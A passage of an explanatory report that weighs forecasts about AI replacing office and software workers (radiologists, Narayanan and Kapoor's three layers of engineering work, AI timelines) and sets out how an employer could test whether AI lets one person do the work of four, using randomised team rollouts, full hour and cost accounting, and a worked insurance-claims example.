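Telemarketing jobs declined, as forecast, but programming jobs declined almost as much despite having the lowest probability in the table. Part of the decline in programming came from employers reclassifying programmers as software developers. The comparison is also not final, because the period starts before Frey and Osborne published and ends well before 2030, which the bureau treats as roughly the end of their forecast period.

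Very large declines are rare. Of 669 occupations that the bureau could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 21 shrank by half or more per decade, and together they had held 1% of all jobs. An occupation that halves every decade loses three quarters of its jobs in 20 years. If employers came to need only one worker in four across most office work, employment would have to fall in a way that has so far happened only in a few small occupations.

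Earlier forecasts based on the features of jobs had similar problems. A prominent attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic adds that the US government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than extending past trends.

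### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding that "it might be ten". He said that "people should stop training radiologists now".

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and a severe shortage of them, according to an economist who spoke to Fortune (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. An ageing population and more frequent use of scans have probably increased demand.

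Economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton make the forecast, separates the prediction about AI from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly wrong, because following it would have made the shortage worse. The prediction could be right for many kinds of image even if radiologists are still needed. Hinton has since said that the forecast was only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

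The growing number of radiologists is consistent with AI making each one more productive. If each radiologist read twice as many scans and hospitals ordered 2.2 times as many, the number of radiologists would still rise by 10%. To find out how much AI has helped, researchers would need to know how much work each radiologist completes.

### Why better models might not replace engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters are making the same mistake about software engineers. They divide engineers' work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for it. In their view, AI has shrunk the middle layer, but better models alone will not remove the need for people in the other two. They conclude that engineers will not face mass layoffs once AI becomes capable enough.

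Suppose that before AI, an engineer spent 8 hours of a 40-hour week deciding, 16 executing and 16 delivering. The table shows how long the same work would take if AI sped up different parts of it.

| Work that AI speeds up | Hours needed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Executing, 8 times as fast | 26 | 1.5 |
| Executing, instantly | 24 | 1.7 |
| Executing instantly, delivering 4 times as fast | 12 | 3.3 |
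| The same, with deciding twice as fast | 8 | 5 |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better coding models to change much, because if AI already makes execution eight times as fast, perfecting it would save little more time. But if AI also speeds up deciding and delivering, one engineer could do the job of four. Their conclusion depends on whether AI has already removed most of the time spent on execution, whether people must keep doing the deciding and delivering, and whether demand for software keeps growing.

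Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about execution on the GitHub study, in which agents greatly increased the amount of code but raised releases by much less. However, other evidence in their essay suggests that execution still takes a lot of human effort. In SWE-chat, a collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the changes developers saved. These developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that supervising agents takes a surprising amount of time. If people spend that time catching AI's mistakes, more reliable models would save some of it.

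Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision. The decision then no longer gives a company an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps getting more complex. As evidence, they note that the US has long been employing fewer programmers, who mostly carry out other people's plans, and more software engineers. This shows that people have moved to higher-level work, but not how many people such work will require in future. For example, a company with four engineers who each plan a feature doesn't necessarily need four people to choose its next product.

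People also have to answer for what a company delivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is too unreliable today for companies to release important software that nobody has fully tested and understood. They also argue that even if AI improves, society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Their argument is partly a recommendation, and some companies are already choosing differently. For example, the company that ordered its developers to double their output now lets AI approve some changes on its own.

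Accountability also doesn't determine how many people a company needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. But one crane operator can move loads that would otherwise take many labourers, so people can stay in control even if one person does the job of four.

Their forecast for employment therefore depends heavily on demand. They believe that people will buy far more software as it gets cheaper, and that demand is far from its limit. Past productivity gains have sometimes raised employment and sometimes cut it. Programmers' pay is only part of the price of software, so demand would have to respond very strongly to lower prices to offset a fourfold gain in productivity.

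Narayanan and Kapoor add that most other professions should be even better protected than software, which has unusually few regulatory barriers. Levanon's figures are consistent with this for lawyers and managers, whose numbers are still growing. The figures are less reassuring for customer service representatives and bookkeepers, who make fewer decisions and have less responsibility for the result.

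### Why better models might replace them after all

The opposing case starts from the record of AI forecasts, which have mostly underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94%.

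The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A leading AI researcher decides which experiments are worth running and judges whether the results are sound. If AI can replace such people, it can do much of the deciding and checking that Narayanan and Kapoor reserve for humans, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't do the same for ordinary software. Engineers who now review every change would then no longer need to.

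On this view, studies of today's bottlenecks can't show where the bottlenecks will be in two years, because a step limits output only until AI can do it well. Coding tools have progressed from completing lines of code to doing whole assignments, and agents now help with some of the review that slowed developers down. Brookings warns that even solid findings about the current generation of AI are weak evidence about the future.

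The best evidence for this case concerns what AI can do, not what employers do with it, and that weakens the case. Todd's review scored capabilities and revenue rather than job losses. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, and the group has sharply changed its forecast of when such AI will arrive. Previously, even its most bullish author gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

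### What would separate the two views

AI has tended to improve faster than forecast, while jobs have tended to disappear more slowly than forecast. Driving is one example. Frey and Osborne recall that in 2004, two economists used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complex for a computer. Six years later, Google announced that it had built self-driving cars. But the United States had 9% more heavy truck drivers in 2018 than in 2008.

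The two sides disagree about why people are still needed. If people mainly make up for AI's mistakes and missing knowledge, better models will reduce the need for their time. That need will fall much less if customers, courts and colleagues insist on a responsible human, or if competition keeps creating harder decisions.

The most informative measurement would be how many hours people spend deciding and delivering per finished feature as models improve, comparing features of similar size and quality. In the example, these two layers take 24 hours for a feature that used to take a week. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that figure should stay fairly close to 24 even when AI writes perfect code. One engineer could do the job of four only if it fell to 10 or less.

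Quality has to stay the same because a company can always save time by checking less. For example, human review fell at the company that ordered its developers to double their output, but that doesn't show that AI can do the checking as well as people can.

AI companies are a good place to look first, because they get the newest models before anyone else and few laws require a person to approve their experiments. If the AI Futures Project is right, their researchers should soon spend much less time choosing experiments and judging results for each advance. Even then, the number of researchers may not fall, because a company that can do research more cheaply may decide to do more.

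## How to test the claim in a workplace

An employer can test the claim by giving AI to some teams before others and comparing how much finished work each team produces per paid hour. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, covers much of the method. It is for people who evaluate public services, but most of it applies to any large office.

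### Define a finished case before AI arrives

The employer first chooses a unit of finished work. For an insurer, this could be a claim that staff have paid or refused and then closed. A legal team could count contracts that a lawyer has approved and returned. A draft doesn't count, because nobody can use it yet. The employer also needs a quality standard, such as a correct payment and no mistake that forces staff to reopen the claim within six months. Setting both before the test starts prevents anyone from choosing the measure that makes AI look best.

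A workplace test should not count repairs as new output. Alenezi (2026) simulated software teams in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*. When simulated teams with weak testing and little time for review used AI to write code, the whole rise in releases came from unplanned repairs. A claims team would show the same false gain if it counted a reopened claim as two finished ones.

The employer then records a few months of results without AI, including how many cases were easy and how many were hard, because a team could appear to speed up by taking simpler cases. The UK guidance also recommends writing down exactly how people work before the change. Otherwise, the results "without AI" could include those of staff who already use a chatbot on their phones.

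Trying the tool first in a team outside the comparison helps keep the test from mainly measuring early problems with the tool. The UK's general evaluation handbook, the Magenta Book, gained an annex on this approach in May 2026, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

### Count every paid hour

The hours should include everyone who works on a case: the person who drafts it, the colleague who checks it, the specialist who corrects it and anyone who supervises an AI agent. AI often moves work from one of these people to another, so timing only the drafter would overstate the gain. The hours should also include training and unpaid overtime.

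Total hours per team are a more reliable measure than hours per case. In an Alibaba trial with 647 customer service workers, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), workers with an AI agent supervised its chats while handling other chats themselves. Their time is hard to divide between the two tasks, but the length of the shift is known. Alibaba also paid workers for eligible chats whether or not the agent handled them. Without such a rule, workers might avoid AI to protect their pay.

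Supervision still takes up working time at most companies. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from Ramp, a company payment card provider, to see when businesses use AI. Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most of the work. The evidence is indirect, because an agent that answers customers would also run less on Sundays if fewer customers wrote then.

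### Add the cost of AI

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked US executives about their total spending on AI, including software, hardware, training and IT support. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026, with a planned average of $3,470 in professional and business services. But more than half expected to spend $200 or less, so a few heavy spenders account for much of the average.

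Ramp's payment records show an even wider range. The monthly figures below are for October 2026 and come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Firms, ranked by AI spending per employee | Per month | Per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $196 |
| Top 10% | $801 | $9,612 |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $122,400 |

The top 1% are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put their spending at $7,449 a month in June, less than half of an engineer's typical salary. These figures cover payments to a fairly narrow group of AI suppliers and leave out the costs of training and IT staff.

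An employer should calculate the cost of AI from each team's own bills instead of a company average. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so an average across all staff would understate the cost for engineers and overstate it for most others.

The employer should also record how much AI each team uses, because prices change quickly. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Fortune (2026) reported that the price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, and Kharazian found a further 21% fall in a single month. Part of the fall may come from firms switching to cheaper models, which could also change the quality of the work.

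If a workplace limits AI spending, the limit should apply during the test, because a trial without one might show gains that staff could not repeat under a cap. Uber, for example, capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

### Give teams AI in random order

An employer can draw lots to decide which teams get AI first. With 12 teams, four might start in January, four in July and four the following January. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without AI. Waiting is also easier to accept than giving AI up, which many developers refused to do in METR's second trial.

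Whole teams should switch to AI together because cases pass from one person to another. If only two of four people get AI and they send twice as many drafts to a checker who serves all four, their colleagues' cases wait longer for checking, and AI looks better in the comparison than it is.

Teams also need enough work. If 40 claims arrive each week, four people will finish 40 with or without AI, and output per paid hour can't rise. The employer can send extra claims from a backlog, or move people to other work one at a time until the team can only just keep up.

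The comparison group for teams with AI should include only teams that don't yet have it. In Alenezi's simulation of 5,000 teams, a simple before-and-after comparison overstated the rise in failed releases by 9%, because failures were becoming more common anyway. A standard regression that also compared teams with earlier adopters understated AI's effects by 8–16%. Comparing only with teams that didn't yet have AI gave nearly the right answer.

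### Follow cases and staffing for months

Some mistakes take a long time to appear. A customer may appeal months after a claim closes, and a missed clause in a contract may not matter until there is a dispute. The employer should count each repair as part of the original case and follow all cases for the same length of time. Otherwise a team that has just started using AI will look good because its mistakes haven't been found yet.

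Published trials are often too short for this. Alibaba's trial of the agent lasted 17 days, and an earlier trial of an AI assistant, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), lasted four weeks. In both, the company gave everyone AI the day after the trial ended. Researchers could still follow up the chats from the trial, but they no longer had a group without AI to use as a comparison for staffing or working habits.

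Hiring, resignations, dismissals, transfers and contractors need separate records. A team that goes from four employees to one but brings in two full-time contractors still uses three people. The UK guidance recommends repeating the evaluation once everyone has the tool, which matters because AI suppliers often update their models.

### Randomise tasks, people, teams or firms

A standard rule gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

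**number in each group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²**

The effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which output per hour rises, which is 0.18 for a 20% gain and 1.39 for a fourfold one. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output per hour. About two thirds of teams are within roughly 20% of the typical team when the spread is 0.2, and within a factor of 2.7 when it is 1. The spreads in the table are assumptions, so an employer should replace them with figures from its own records.

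| What chance assigns | What the trial can detect | What distorts it | Assumed spread | Total needed to detect a 20% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Time saved on a piece of work | People hold back tasks they want to do with AI | 1 | 960 tasks |
| People | One person's output | Colleagues share AI output and reviewers | 0.4 | 150 people |
| Teams | Finished work, including review and handovers | Teams exchange staff or cases | 0.2 | 40 teams |
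| Firms | Sales and hiring | A few fast-growing firms dominate the average | 1 | 960 firms |

The figure for tasks fits the experience of METR, whose second trial still had wide confidence intervals with more than 800 tasks.

Large companies can easily randomise people. *Generative AI in Action* covers 5,940 new customer service agents and about 2.56 million chats. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a trial in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This doesn't show that AI doubled anyone's output, because a pair doesn't necessarily produce twice as much as one person.

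Fewer than 40 teams may be enough if the employer tracks each one for long enough, because comparing each team with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between teams. In Alenezi's simulation, a year of data from 12 teams was enough to detect a rise of about 20% in releases. Detecting a rise of about four percentage points in the share of releases that failed took about 50 teams, and showing that weaker teams suffered more took about 400. These numbers assume perfect records, so real trials would need more teams. A small trial that finds no significant rise in errors therefore doesn't show that quality held up.

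A fourfold gain in output is much easier to detect than a small one. Suppose an employer randomly gives AI to four of eight similar teams, and all four then outperform the rest. If AI made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four teams from eight. Eight teams are therefore enough to test the claim about output, but not to detect small changes in quality.

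Few small firms have eight similar teams. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that trials with whole teams or offices are very costly to organise and that the firms willing to run them tend to be large. Small firms could pool their results.

A trial that randomises firms can show effects on sales and hiring. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran such a trial with 515 startups. All of them received AI tools and technical training, but only a randomly chosen group saw case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). That group completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, while its demand for labour did not change.

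The trial measures the value of knowing where to use AI, since both groups had the tools. It doesn't show that each worker did the job of two, because tasks rose far less than revenue, the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a startup with few customers can double its sales by finding one more. When researchers can't randomise firms, they can look for accidents of timing, such as the contract-review dates in the study of GitHub Copilot.

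### An invented example: four people who handle claims

In this invented example, four people handle insurance claims. Each works 40 paid hours a week, 8 in meetings and 32 on claims. AI makes drafting four times as fast, but checking the drafts takes longer and more mistakes get through.

| Hours per claim | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file and drafting a decision | 2.0 | 0.5 |
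| Checking the draft | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Calls with the customer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Repairing mistakes later | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Before AI, each person finishes 32 ÷ 3.2 = 10 claims a week, and the team finishes 40. With AI, each finishes 32 ÷ 2.4 = 13.3, and the team finishes 53. An hour of work costs $50. AI costs $200 per person per week, which equals 4 more paid hours and is slightly more than the top 10% of firms spend.

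| What the calculation includes | Finished claims per paid hour | Gain, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 1 |
| Faster drafting, with meetings and all other work unchanged | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Extra checking as well | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Extra repairs as well | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| The cost of AI as well | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Amdahl's law would give 1.6 rather than 1.9 for faster drafting alone, because it assumes that meetings grow with the number of claims.

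At the old caseload of 40 claims a week, the team needs three people with AI instead of four. If the caseload rises to 60, it needs 4.5 people with AI and six without. AI then saves the work of 1.5 people, but the team still has to grow.

The cost per claim falls from $200 to $165 if the team shrinks to three or finds enough work for four. If all four stay and still handle only 40 claims, the cost rises to $220, because the insurer pays for AI on top of the same wages. If the insurer spent as much on AI as the top 1% of firms, about $2,350 a week per person, each person's output would have to rise 2.2-fold to keep the cost per claim at $200.

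Early results could look much better than later ones because, as in the queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo, missed mistakes come back later as repairs. Repairs average 0.4 hours per claim because one claim in ten contains a missed mistake that takes 4 hours to repair. Suppose the team goes back to checking each draft for only 0.4 hours, and one claim in four contains such a mistake. Until these claims come back, each new claim takes 1.5 hours, including drafting and calls, and the team appears to work 2.1 times as fast. Once the repairs arrive, each claim takes an average of 2.5 hours, slightly more than with careful checking.

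### What would confirm or refute the claim

The test would confirm the claim about output if, after months of follow-up, teams with AI finished at least four times as many acceptable cases per paid hour as teams without it, and the whole confidence interval for that ratio was at four or above. If the whole interval is below four, the test refutes the claim for that kind of work and those tools. An interval that includes four, such as three to five, leaves the question open.

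A further test of the claim about staff is whether one person can handle the old team's caseload for several months without a growing backlog, more mistakes, or help from contractors and other departments. The employer could reduce the team in steps and stop if any of these problems arose.

In the invented team, one person would have to finish 40 claims in 32 hours, or one every 48 minutes. Calls with customers take 36 of those minutes, which leaves 12 for drafting, checking and repairs. Someone working alone might need no team meetings, but that would add only 12 minutes per claim. So even instant drafting would not be enough unless AI also took over most of the checking or the calls.

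Employers also need to decide whether to measure savings in hours or money. If one person with AI produced as much as four without it, but the AI cost as much as that person's wages, the cost of processing each claim would fall only by half.
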